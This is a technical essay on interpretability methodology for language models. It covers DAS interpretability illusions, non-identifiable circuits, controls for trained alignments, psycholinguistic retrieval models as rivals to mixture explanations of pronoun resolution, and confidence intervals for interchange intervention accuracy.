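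Another part of the compensation comes from head 7 in layer 10, which normally lowered the score by 1.25 but raised it by 0.27 without the name-copying heads. This change of 1.52 is larger than the combined change of about 1.03 in the four backup heads with reported gains. This head is also one of the two that Ortu and colleagues found lowering the logit of "Google". Because it suppresses copied answers, it has less to suppress once the copying stops. A fixed weight could not describe its contribution, which depends on whether another mechanism has produced an answer for it to suppress.

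The same could happen with pronouns. If removing one head makes Qwen2.5-7B much more accurate, binding may have been contributing throughout, or it may have become stronger after the removal. A better test would swap the binding state in the intact network and again with recency removed, then compare the effects on the logits. If the contributions of the two mechanisms add, the effects should be the same. If swapping has no effect in the intact network but a large one after the removal, binding was inactive at first, either because the network had selected recency or because binding serves as a backup. If the effect is present in the intact network and grows after the removal, that would mean both mechanisms were running and recency had been suppressing binding.

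## Could the search for a mechanism create the mechanism it finds?

To swap the binding state and the recency state separately, a researcher first has to find where each one is, usually with DAS. DAS trains a rotation until swaps produce the answers that the hypothesis predicts, so the hypothesis under test also supplies the training signal. Suppose a researcher runs DAS for binding, recency and stereotype in turn and gets a good score each time. The argument for three mechanisms would then go like this:

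1. For each mechanism, DAS found a subspace in which swaps give the answers that the mechanism predicts.
2. Swaps can have this effect only if the subspace carries the mechanism's variable and the network reads it there on ordinary inputs.
3. No single computation could have produced all three successes.
4. Therefore the network uses three mechanisms.

The scores support only the opening claim. A swap can put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces, so the answer may change for a reason that doesn't apply in ordinary runs. Several hypotheses may also fit the same computation.

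### A swap through a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network. The network turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which always equals *x*. The input reaches the output through *h*₃. The network also copies *x* to *h*₁, but *h*₁ has no effect on the output. The output does depend on *h*₂, but *h*₂ is dormant, meaning that it has the same value, 0, on every input.

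Now take a base of 1 and a source of 5, and swap along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂, which is the unit vector *v* = (0.71, 0.71, 0). A swap along one direction changes the base state *h_b* to

$$h^{*}=h_b+\big(v\cdot h_s-v\cdot h_b\big)\,v .$$

The base state (1, 0, 1) has a projection of 0.71 on *v*, and the source state (5, 0, 5) has a projection of 3.54. The difference is 2.83, and multiplying it by *v* gives (2, 2, 0).

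| Swap | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₁ only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along *v* | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The swap along *v* gives the source's answer for every pair of inputs, so the hypothesis that *v* carries *x* has an IIA of 1. But *h*₃ still holds the base's value. The swap took information from the unread copy in *h*₁ and put part of it into *h*₂, which the output reads, although no information takes that path in ordinary runs.

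### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using a task in which a sentence repeats one of two names and the model should continue with the other. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the right name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and in the neurons of that layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron, the part of a layer that processes each token separately). The earlier research had found no significant role for this MLP.

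The MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the rest of the network, just like *h*₁. The table gives the average reduction in the right name's lead over the wrong one, in logits, followed by IIA. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

| Swap | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
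|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7%, 4.2% | 140.7%, 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5%, 0.2% | 127.5%, 63.1% |
| Whole vector | −8%, 0% | 123.6%, 54.8% |

In the residual stream, the three swaps have similar effects. In the MLP, leaving the unread part of the direction out of the swap removes most of the effect, and swapping all the neurons slightly favours the right name. For the residual stream, "unread" means unread by the three main name-copying heads, because every direction there can affect at least one later component.

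DAS had not just memorised its training examples, since the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction among the neurons, and its effect was even stronger. Random weights can't contain a learned mechanism, so the direction must get its effect from the signal already in the residual stream and from the later layers that use it.

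The MLP might instead contain two real position signals that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues admit they can't rule this out for a particular MLP, but they expect similar directions in every MLP between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. It would be surprising if all of these MLPs contained cancelling signals.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that even *h*₃, the obviously correct direction in the small network, fails the test of removing the unread part, because what remains of the direction moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

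This does show that the test is unreliable in the small network. The same calculation gives 2.6 for *v*, so the dormant route would look more genuine than *h*₃. Wu and colleagues add that rescaling the remaining part to length 1 would make the loss larger, but a direct calculation with that rescaling gives 5 for both directions. Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden numbers exchanges the roles of *v* and *h*₃. Their case about GPT-2 doesn't depend on this example, since swapping the whole MLP and randomising its weights are separate tests.

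For GPT-2, Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4% as a failed search, because the model gets about 92% of the sentences right. They reproduced the contrast between the MLP, with an IIA of 4%, and the residual stream, with 70%. They also note that halving the right name's lead in logits can mean very little. If its probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component seldom reverses an answer alone, and that three components with this much effect would together. The disagreement matters for mixtures because anyone looking for small contributions to the logits would count the 46.7% effect as one.

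Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. With one pair, DAS only has to find a direction that makes the network return the source's answer, so it supports only the trivial high-level model. A meaningful search would train on many examples and test on others, as the experiment with names did.

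Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since everything in the small network also passes through its three hidden numbers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided the problem in their list experiments by swapping the whole residual stream at the final token, so they had no direction to train.

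### When the map can be anything

A rotation is only one kind of alignment map, which is a reversible function that translates the network's state into coordinates for the high-level variables. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, every algorithm for a task has a perfect alignment with every network that meets five conditions:

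- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs never produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if every state identifies its input, the map can recover the input from the state, run the algorithm on it and write the algorithm's variables into the coordinates. After a swap, it can convert the new coordinates into a state that gives the predicted answer. The map performs all the computation that the researcher then attributes to the network. The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the map or that the map will work on new inputs.

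To see what training can find, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. In their first task, a network judged whether two pairs of objects were either both matching or both mismatched. For the hypothesis that the network first checks each pair for equality, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, but non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights. However, no map scored much above 50% for the hypothesis that the intermediate variable is the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their map's limited capacity, because the network's state seemed to contain the object's identity.

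They then used the task with names to test Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn the task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

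When the test sentences used names absent from training, the non-linear map scored poorly. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read the sentence's structure.

### Why linear maps are only part of the answer

These results favour linear maps, since the scores of those maps at least depended on what the network had learned. But the false direction in GPT-2's MLP was also linear, and had only one dimension. Linear maps can also be very flexible. A rotation of Alpaca's 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million adjustable values, and Boundless DAS also adjusts the size of the subspace. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which they take as a hint that even a linear map may learn some of the task.

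Restricting the maps also has a drawback, because networks appear to encode some variables non-linearly and a rotation can miss these. Researchers had a similar argument about how complex a probe should be, and Sutter and colleagues note that it was never settled.

The best general evidence for DAS comes from *MIB*, a 2025 benchmark covering four tasks and five models. DAS did best at locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. This shows that training on a hypothesis finds more effective places to intervene than choosing from ready-made features. But DAS trains on the kind of result that the benchmark measures, so its lead doesn't establish that the network uses the subspaces DAS finds.

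*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components brought substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark. These methods may have found variables that a rotation misses, or they may have done more of the computation themselves. Running the winning methods on untrained networks would help distinguish these explanations.

### Many explanations for one network

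Several explanations can pass the same tests even when nobody trains an alignment. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking whether only the first is true or only the second is.

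Méloux and colleagues tested just two algorithms on this network and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm. They also searched in the other direction, first listing the parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then looking for logical rules that fit the neurons. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

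As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one alignment, and none had only one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, but the reduction levelled off beyond four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

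These totals exaggerate the disagreement about mechanisms, because two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR is also an easy test for an explanation to pass, because it has only four inputs, ignoring noise, and two outputs. Still, two different algorithms reached perfect IIA in the same network. High scores for binding and recency could likewise be two descriptions of the same computation.

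Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it may be good enough if it predicts and controls the network's behaviour. That standard is reasonable for a weighted equation used for forecasting, but saying that a model uses three mechanisms at once is a stronger claim.

### Many circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar when GPT-2 had to choose the right name. They searched for circuits, small sets of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, and penalised each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of these circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500, chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits.

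Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for the task coexist and are active in normal operation, but their own figures cast some doubt on this. The network without the first circuit still contained about 93% of the second, yet it chose the right name only 46% of the time. Either the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

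The circuits also show signs of a common core. The two circuits share about twice the 46 connections expected by chance. Across 20 searches, 11 connections appeared in every circuit, which would practically never happen by chance when each circuit uses about 3% of the network. With only those 11 connections, the model chose the right name over 90% of the time, and with only three of them it did so 86.7% of the time.

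Those three connections lead from the input through the first MLP to head 7 in layer 10. In the intact network, this head suppresses copied names and on average reduces the right name's lead. In the isolated circuit, it receives no input that would direct its attention, so it probably attends about equally to every token and suppresses each name. It suppresses the repeated name more because that name appears twice, which leaves the right name ahead. If so, the isolated circuit gives the right answer through a head that usually reduces that answer's lead.

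Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is unnecessary. Searches that excluded the three connections failed on the whole task but succeeded when run on each of the two sentence patterns separately. However, the right name always comes first in one pattern and second in the other, so a circuit for a single pattern could select the name by its position, without detecting which name the sentence repeats.

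The choice of training target also affected how much the circuits agreed. With a method called Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the target was only the right choice of name, but by 34% when it was the network's whole probability distribution. Chen and colleagues think the larger overlap comes from connections that preserve the general output and have little to do with the task. It may also mean that a more demanding target rules out some explanations. In both cases, the number of mechanisms a search appears to find depends partly on its training target.

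### How the search affects a mixture

The score of each mechanism in a mixture depends on both the network and the search. A flexible search can make a mechanism look real when the network doesn't use it. For example, if a network uses only recency, binding would still score 1.0 with a subspace large enough to move the whole state, provided the source passages are ones where recency and binding predict the same pronoun.

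A weak search can instead miss a mechanism that exists. In their reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues searched the attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 for the signal about which name came first. Each head had an IIA of 0% on its own, and the two most important heads together stayed below 20%. The combined output of all the heads in the layer reached about 48%, and the residual stream after the layer reached about 69%. Someone who had tested only single heads would have concluded that the signal wasn't there.

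If one mechanism scores 0.8 and another 0.6, the difference may therefore come from the search. A fair comparison would give every mechanism the same subspace size, amount of training data and number of attempts, although a non-linearly encoded variable would still be at a disadvantage. The weighted equation for pronouns largely avoids this problem because its probabilities come from swaps of the whole state, but the claim that each mechanism has its own subspace does not.

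A subspace can also align perfectly with the variable being tested while representing a different one. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that aligned perfectly with whether one word entails another, as "flowers" entails "plants", but they could split it into parts that represented the identities of the words. The relation between the words follows from their identities, so the network may not have computed it yet at that point. They could not similarly split the subspace for whether two objects are equal, which makes equality a more convincing case of an intermediate variable.

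### Controls for a trained alignment

Swapping random subspaces of equal size, as in the Alpaca study, is the easiest control to run and gives a minimum baseline for the score. But random subspaces are untrained, so this control can't show how much of the score comes from training the subspace.

A researcher can measure how much the search itself contributes by running it on an untrained network. If DAS scores 0.75 there and 0.80 on the trained network, most of the score does not reflect what the network has learned. A low score on the untrained network is less conclusive, because the false direction in GPT-2 depended on later layers that had learned to read the position signal, and a fully random network has no such layers. Makelov and colleagues' version randomises only the component under study, so it is the better test for dormant routes.

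Testing deliberately false hypotheses shows what the search can fit in a trained network. For pronouns, one could assign "he", "she" or "they" to each of the 60 occupations at random and train DAS as if these were the stereotypes. The best stereotype score for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.74, which would mean little if the random assignment scored 0.70. Sutter and colleagues mention that Arora and colleagues have already used such a control, adapted from research on probes, to test causal alignments.

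Testing on unseen names and templates catches memorisation, as it did with the non-linear maps for Pythia. It doesn't catch dormant routes, because the false direction in GPT-2 worked on new templates too. Researchers therefore need both this test and the one on an untrained network.

Transfer between datasets is a stricter test if the rival hypotheses make different predictions on the new data. In the pronoun study, it separated recency from binding and stereotype, but did not separate those two from each other. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) sorts examples into clusters and finds a circuit for each, because pooling the examples can blend different mechanisms into one circuit. As a useful baseline, it compares these circuits with circuits from matched random groups of examples. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for problems with three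 operands also worked for problems with two, but the two-operand circuit did not work for problems with three. A researcher who tested transfer in only one direction could miss this difference.

Successful transfer can also mean that a component matters for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests for this by removing the circuit for one task and measuring the damage to others. For most of the larger circuits made up of whole components, removing another task's circuit damaged performance about as much as removing the task's own. In the Gemma-2 models, one method found identical circuits for Boolean logic and for choosing the right name. The equivalent check for pronouns would be to swap the binding subspace during an unrelated task, such as adding numbers. If the answers changed just as often, the subspace would not be specific to binding.

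## How can a real mixture be told from a single hypothesis nobody has tried?

Even if binding, recency and stereotype all passed the controls for DAS, they could still be three pieces of evidence that a single process combines. A doctor, for example, can use a patient's temperature, pulse and age in a single method of diagnosis. A single process of this kind is the most serious alternative to the mixture, because psychologists already use one to explain how people read and because it leads to the same equation.

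### One retrieval with three cues

To understand a verb, a reader has to find its subject, which may be several words back. *Models of retrieval in sentence comprehension* (Nicenboim and Vasishth, 2016) describes a model of this search that Lewis and Vasishth proposed in 2005. In this model, memory holds each word or phrase as a set of features, such as "singular" or "nominative". The verb supplies cues, and every item in memory gains activation for each cue it matches. The model then adds random noise, and the reader retrieves the item with the highest activation.

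For pronouns, the blank could supply three cues: the pronoun should go with the technician, it should be recent, and it should suit technicians in general. If *g*, *r* and *s* are the pronouns that match these cues, the activation of pronoun *a* is

$$A(a)=w_G\,\mathbf 1\{a=g\}+w_R[r]\,\mathbf 1\{a=r\}+w_S[s]\,\mathbf 1\{a=s\}+\varepsilon_a .$$

This is the score in Trinley and colleagues' equation, apart from the noise ε. The noise turns scores into probabilities. In Lewis and Vasishth's model, an item's retrieval time is proportional to *e* to the power of −*A*, so retrieval works like a race that the most active item wins. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail, the items' chances of winning are a softmax of their scores.

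With the weights from the earlier technician example (0.69, 1.10 and 1.61), "they", "she" and "he" run at relative speeds of 2, 3 and 5. They win 20%, 30% and 50% of races, the same percentages the weighted equation gives. Nicenboim and Vasishth assume normally distributed noise, which would give slightly different probabilities.

Some theories of human memory multiply the cues instead of adding them, but this doesn't help separate the accounts. If "he" is both recent and stereotypical, multiplying gives it a speed of 3 × 5 = 15. Adding the natural logarithms of 3 and 5 (1.10 and 1.61) and then taking the exponential gives the same number.

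So even a perfect fit of the pronoun equation couldn't show that a network has three mechanisms. In Lewis and Vasishth's full model, each cue divides a limited amount of activation among all the items that match it. The model therefore predicts that a cue will help the right item less when something else in the text also matches it. The pronoun equation doesn't predict this, because its weights are fixed.

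### What would make the mechanisms separate?

One possible criterion for a real mixture is that each mechanism has its own variable, which researchers can change without changing the others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, include this kind of modularity in their account of what it means for a system to implement a computation. By that standard, separate states for binding, recency and stereotype would be evidence of a mixture. But a single retrieval process would also have to represent these cues before combining them. Even three perfectly separate subspaces would therefore show only that the network has three variables, not whether one process uses them all.

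The criterion is also easier to meet than it sounds. Geiger and colleagues discuss the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. One circuit checks each pair and compares the results. Another checks only the first pair and works out the final answer directly from all four objects. The second circuit can still count as an implementation of the first, because its result for the first pair and its final answer together show whether the second pair is equal. But changing the result for the first pair alone is awkward, because a researcher must set that value and also replace the rule that computes the final answer.

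Geiger and colleagues accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, but they doubt that it always makes a good explanation, which should also help people predict the system's behaviour on untested inputs. This standard is more useful for pronouns, because a network that stored only a total score for each pronoun might also count as having three variables if we allowed elaborate enough interventions.

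A second criterion is that each mechanism uses different components, such as different attention heads. Meeting it is stronger evidence of a mixture, but a single retrieval process can also have specialised parts. For example, some heads might carry the cue about the technician and others the cue about recency, before a shared step compares the candidates.

The third criterion, separate failures, helps to look for that common step. A researcher could damage one component at a time and refit the equation:

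| Damage | Binding, recency and stereotype weights | They | She | He |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69, 1.10, 1.61 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Binding removed | 0, 1.10, 1.61 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| All weights halved | 0.35, 0.55, 0.81 | 26% | 32% | 42% |

We would expect the last row if a shared retrieval step were damaged. The middle row is consistent with three mechanisms, but also with one process that has lost a cue. It is therefore easier to find evidence for a single process than to rule one out. Even the last row needs a check on unrelated tasks, because damage to a component the whole network depends on could also weaken all three.

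Geiger and colleagues discuss another requirement that could help. A state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. If the network has a general record of the technician's pronoun, a mistake in that record should affect more than how the network fills the blank. After a swap that changes the record from "they" to "she", the network should also answer "she" when asked directly which pronoun the passage used for the technician. If only the blank changes, the state is probably a cue for filling blanks rather than a record of who uses which pronoun.

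### Strategy mixtures in people

Psychologists have had to separate mixtures from single processes without being able to swap anything in the brain. An early example is the search for a simple model of how long first-graders take to answer addition problems, in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*. According to the min model, a child who adds 3 and 6 starts at 6 and counts up three steps to 9, so the time to answer should rise in a straight line with the smaller number. This prediction held in Europe and North America, for groups and for individual children.

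In his 1987 study, *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*, the psychologist Siegler recorded children's solution times and what they said they had done. When he averaged over all trials and strategies, he found the same straight line as earlier researchers, but he still concluded that "the min model is wrong".

An invented example shows how a straight line can appear when nobody counts up from the larger number. Suppose children either remember the answer, which takes 2 seconds, or use their fingers, which takes 10:

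| Smaller number | Share of trials with fingers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.8 s |
| 2 | 20% | 3.6 s |
| 3 | 30% | 4.4 s |
| 4 | 40% | 5.2 s |

The average time rises by exactly 0.8 seconds with each step, although neither strategy takes longer for larger numbers. A single hypothesis fits the averages perfectly because they are taken over a mixture of the two strategies.

Nicenboim and Vasishth found the opposite problem. They compared two theories of how readers of German retrieve a subject, using sentences such as one about a philanthropist "who had greeted the assistant of the director". They measured how long readers spent on the auxiliary verb "had" and then asked who had greeted someone. The assistant and the director were both singular in half the sentences, matching the verb's cue for a singular subject, and both plural in the rest. The 183 participants each read 20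 relevant sentences.

One theory was the race already described. The other, called direct access, says that retrieval takes the same time on average whatever it returns. If it returns the wrong noun, the reader sometimes notices, goes back and repairs the mistake. The probability of a correct answer is then

$$P(\text{correct})=\theta+(1-\theta)\,\theta_b ,$$

where θ is the chance of getting the right noun at first and θ_b is the chance of repairing a mistake. Correct answers are thus a mixture of quick successes and slower repairs.

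Both theories predict that singular competitors slow readers down on average, but they differ on whether right or wrong answers should be faster. In the simple race, the right noun has more activation and usually finishes sooner, so correct answers should be faster. With direct access, repairs should make correct answers slower, and in the data they were slower. The fitted model estimated that repairs happen 48% of the time and add 120 milliseconds, with a plausible range of 30 to 231 milliseconds for the added time.

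To check that the mixture didn't fit better just because it was more flexible, Nicenboim and Vasishth divided the data into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. They then summed the log probability density each theory assigned to the held-out results. Direct access scored 110 higher, with a standard error of 28. The difference is clear, but it averages only about 0.03 per sentence.

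Then they changed the race's assumption that every noun has the same amount of noise, making the wrong nouns noisier as well as slower. Suppose the right noun always takes 400 milliseconds, and a wrong one takes anything from 200 to 1,000 with equal probability. The wrong noun is slower on average, at 600 milliseconds, but it wins only when it takes less than 400. It therefore wins a quarter of the races, with an average time of 300 milliseconds, so wrong answers are now faster than right ones without any repairs.

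The revised race model did as well as the mixture. Its lead of 22 is weak evidence that it is better, because the standard error was 18. The first comparison had favoured a mixture only because it left out this version of the single process. A comparison for pronouns could favour a mixture for the same reason if the only single hypotheses it includes are binding, recency and stereotype, each acting alone.

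### A test plan for pronouns

A fair test compares explicit rival hypotheses, mainly three mechanisms that add together, a switch between mechanisms, a single retrieval with three cues, and a simpler rule such as repeating the first pronoun. Before testing a language model, a researcher should simulate answers under each hypothesis and check that the analysis identifies the one that generated them. Nicenboim and Vasishth similarly checked that their method could recover known parameters from simulated data.

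The next step is to find passages on which the candidate rules disagree. Three pronouns can't give five rules five different answers, but two passages together can. In the first passage, the customer is "she", the technician is "they", and the customer is then "she" again. In the second, the receptionist is "he" and the customer, who comes later, is "they". The blank refers to the technician in the first passage and the receptionist in the second. The stereotypes are those of Llama-3.1-8B:

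| Rule | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun tied to the person | they | he |
| Most recent pronoun | she | they |
| Stereotype | he | she |
| First pronoun | she | he |
| Always "he" | he | he |

No two rows are the same. A mixture wouldn't follow one row throughout, but its weights would have to account for the probabilities on both passages.

Longer passages offer an even stricter test. Trinley and colleagues used at most one distractor sentence, while RUFF has up to five, all about the same other person. Extra distractors don't change which pronouns binding, recency and stereotype predict, so if the weights are fixed, the equation must give the same probabilities for one distractor as for five. But in the theory of human retrieval, activation decays with time and grows when something is retrieved again, so the technician's pronoun should gradually become less likely.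 If its weight fell by 0.2 with each extra sentence, the probability of "they" in the earlier example would drop from 20% to 10% by the fifth distractor.

Giving the equation a different weight for every number of distractors would make it fit, but it would then predict nothing about a longer passage. It would be more convincing to fit a rule for how the weight declines, using passages with one to three distractors, and test it on passages with four and five.

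The shared activation in Lewis and Vasishth's model suggests another test, replacing the customer with an engineer who uses the same pronoun. Engineers resemble technicians more than customers do, so the cue "technician" may partly match both people and help the right one less. The weighted equation predicts no change, since all three labels stay the same. A decline in the cue's help would show that binding works by matching similar items. It wouldn't show that recency and stereotype enter the same retrieval, so a researcher would still need to look for damage that weakens all three.

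Testing on new occupations would show whether the stereotype term captures the effect of stereotypes. One could fit the weights on 40 of the 60 occupations and test them on the other 20. If passages about nurses appear in both sets, a good score may depend on something peculiar to nurses. Llama-3.1-8B suits this test because its stereotypes vary by occupation, unlike those of OLMo-2-1B.

Replacing the stereotype label with the model's actual probabilities would also help. The equation currently treats an occupation for which the model gives "he" 51% the same as one for which it gives 99%. If the stereotype affects the choice, the second occupation should push the model towards "he" more strongly, and the same pattern should hold for occupations left out of the fitting.

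In their simplest versions, the rivals make the following predictions:

| Test | Three mechanisms added | One mechanism per passage | One retrieval with three cues | First pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More distractor sentences | No change | No change, or a sudden jump | Gradual decline of the technician's pronoun | No change |
| Engineer instead of customer | No change | No change | Technician's pronoun loses ground | No change |
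| New occupation with another stereotype | Shift in every passage | Shift only where stereotype is selected | Shift in every passage | No change |
| Recency and binding states swapped separately | Both swaps have an effect | Only one can | Both do, up to the retrieval step | Neither does |

The third row can't distinguish added mechanisms from added cues. In the fourth, the layer at which the contributions arrive may help. If a common retrieval step adds all three contributions, they should reach the final token at the same layer and through the same heads. Three mechanisms could deliver them at different layers, but they don't have to.

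### How much could any explanation predict?

After collecting the data, a researcher can start with an equation that has only a constant for each pronoun, then add terms for the first pronoun, recency, stereotype and binding one at a time. The researcher should test all of these nested models on the same held-out passages and vary the order in which the terms are added, because a term that overlaps with another looks more useful if it is added first.

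The scores also need a ceiling, which psychologists often set at the level at which repeated measurements of the same person agree. A language model gives the same probabilities every time it runs on the same passage, so repeated runs can't provide a useful ceiling. But its probabilities do differ between passages that have the same three labels. An equation that uses only those labels must give all these passages the same prediction, so this variation limits how well it can score.

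For *n* passages with the same labels, let *p_i* be the network's probabilities on passage *i*, *p̄* their average, and *q* the equation's prediction. Using the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D* as the measure of error,

$$\frac1n\sum_i D(p_i\,\|\,q)=\frac1n\sum_i D(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)+D(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

The first part on the right remains even with the best possible use of the labels, so only a new variable could reduce it. The second part comes from combining the labels badly.

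Suppose the network gives "they" a probability of 0.7 in half the passages and 0.3 in the other half, and gives "she" the rest. The average for "they" is 0.5, but the equation predicts 0.6. The total error is 0.148 bits, of which 0.119 comes from the differences between passages and 0.029 from the gap between the equation's prediction and the average. Adjusting the weights could therefore remove at most a fifth of the error. The researcher would do better to look for how the two sets of passages differ, as in the bucket search for missing variables.

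This is probably the most useful check for an untried hypothesis. If almost all the error lies in the first part, something outside the three labels affects the answer. If both parts have almost no error, the labels are sufficient for those passages, although a different process could still be producing the probabilities.

### How certain is a score?

Small differences between rivals mean little without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a score such as IIA as an estimate of an average over a population of inputs and interventions. For *n* independent swaps, each with a score between 0 and 1, a simple interval around the observed average θ̂ is

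$$\hat\theta\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With δ = 0.05, the interval contains the true average at least 95% of the time. The margin is 0.19 with 50 swaps and 0.02 with about 4,600.

If each swap either succeeds or fails, an exact binomial interval is narrower. In Llama-3.1-8B, binding's best score was 0.78 and stereotype's was 0.74. If these are 39 and 37 successes out of 50, the exact interval for binding runs from about 0.64 to 0.88, so we can't rank the two. The diagnostic datasets are much larger. A fifth of 14,400 items is 2,880, which would reduce the simple margin to 0.025.

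That assumes the swaps are independent, which is optimistic for passages built from templates. If every passage about the same occupation gave the same result, even the full dataset would contain only 60 independent observations, and the margin would be 0.18. The true margin is probably between these two extremes. Resampling whole occupations would give a more realistic interval than resampling single passages.

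The formula also assumes that the researcher chose the number of swaps in advance. Someone who checks after every hundred swaps and stops when the score looks good will report too high a score. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher checks the score. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. After 1,000 swaps, its margin is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for the fixed interval.

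A betting method narrows the margin when the results vary little. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets against that value. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rules out any value for which the gambler reaches 20. For example, with a fixed bet of one half against the value 0.5, each successful swap multiplies the gambler's money by 1.25, so 14 successes in a row are enough to rule out 0.5. On circuits in GPT-2 small, this method had margins of about 0.005 after 2,000 tests, compared with 0.070 for the simpler sequence.

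Researchers should test rival hypotheses on the same swaps, because the difference between two scores usually varies less than either score. In one of Asiaee's tests, the scores for two ways of simplifying an image classifier differed by 0.033. The simple method of calculating the margin of error for this difference gave 0.067 and the betting method gave 0.016, so only the betting method could tell the two apart.

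The choice of swaps matters as much as their number. One simplified version of the classifier agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. For pronouns, the equivalent choice is what share of the swaps make the rival hypotheses disagree. A researcher may want to oversample these swaps and then correct for it by weighting the results. If these swaps make up 10% of the population but 50% of the tests, each gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the others gets 1.8.

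None of these intervals accounts for the search over layers. Choosing the layer with the highest score selects partly for a high true IIA and partly for upward chance error, which is why the best of 16 scores in the earlier calculation averaged about 0.81 when the true IIA was 0.70.

This also distorts comparisons between mechanisms. If recency works equally well at ten layers and binding works at only one, recency's best score is the highest of ten noisy scores. It will tend to be higher than binding's even if both mechanisms have the same true accuracy at their best layers.

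A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of layers. For 16 layers and 50 swaps each, this raises the simple margin from 0.19 to 0.25. The wider interval accounts for the choice among layers, but the chosen layer's score is still biased upward. To remove the bias, a researcher can choose the layer with one set of passages and measure its score with another, preferably one with different occupations.
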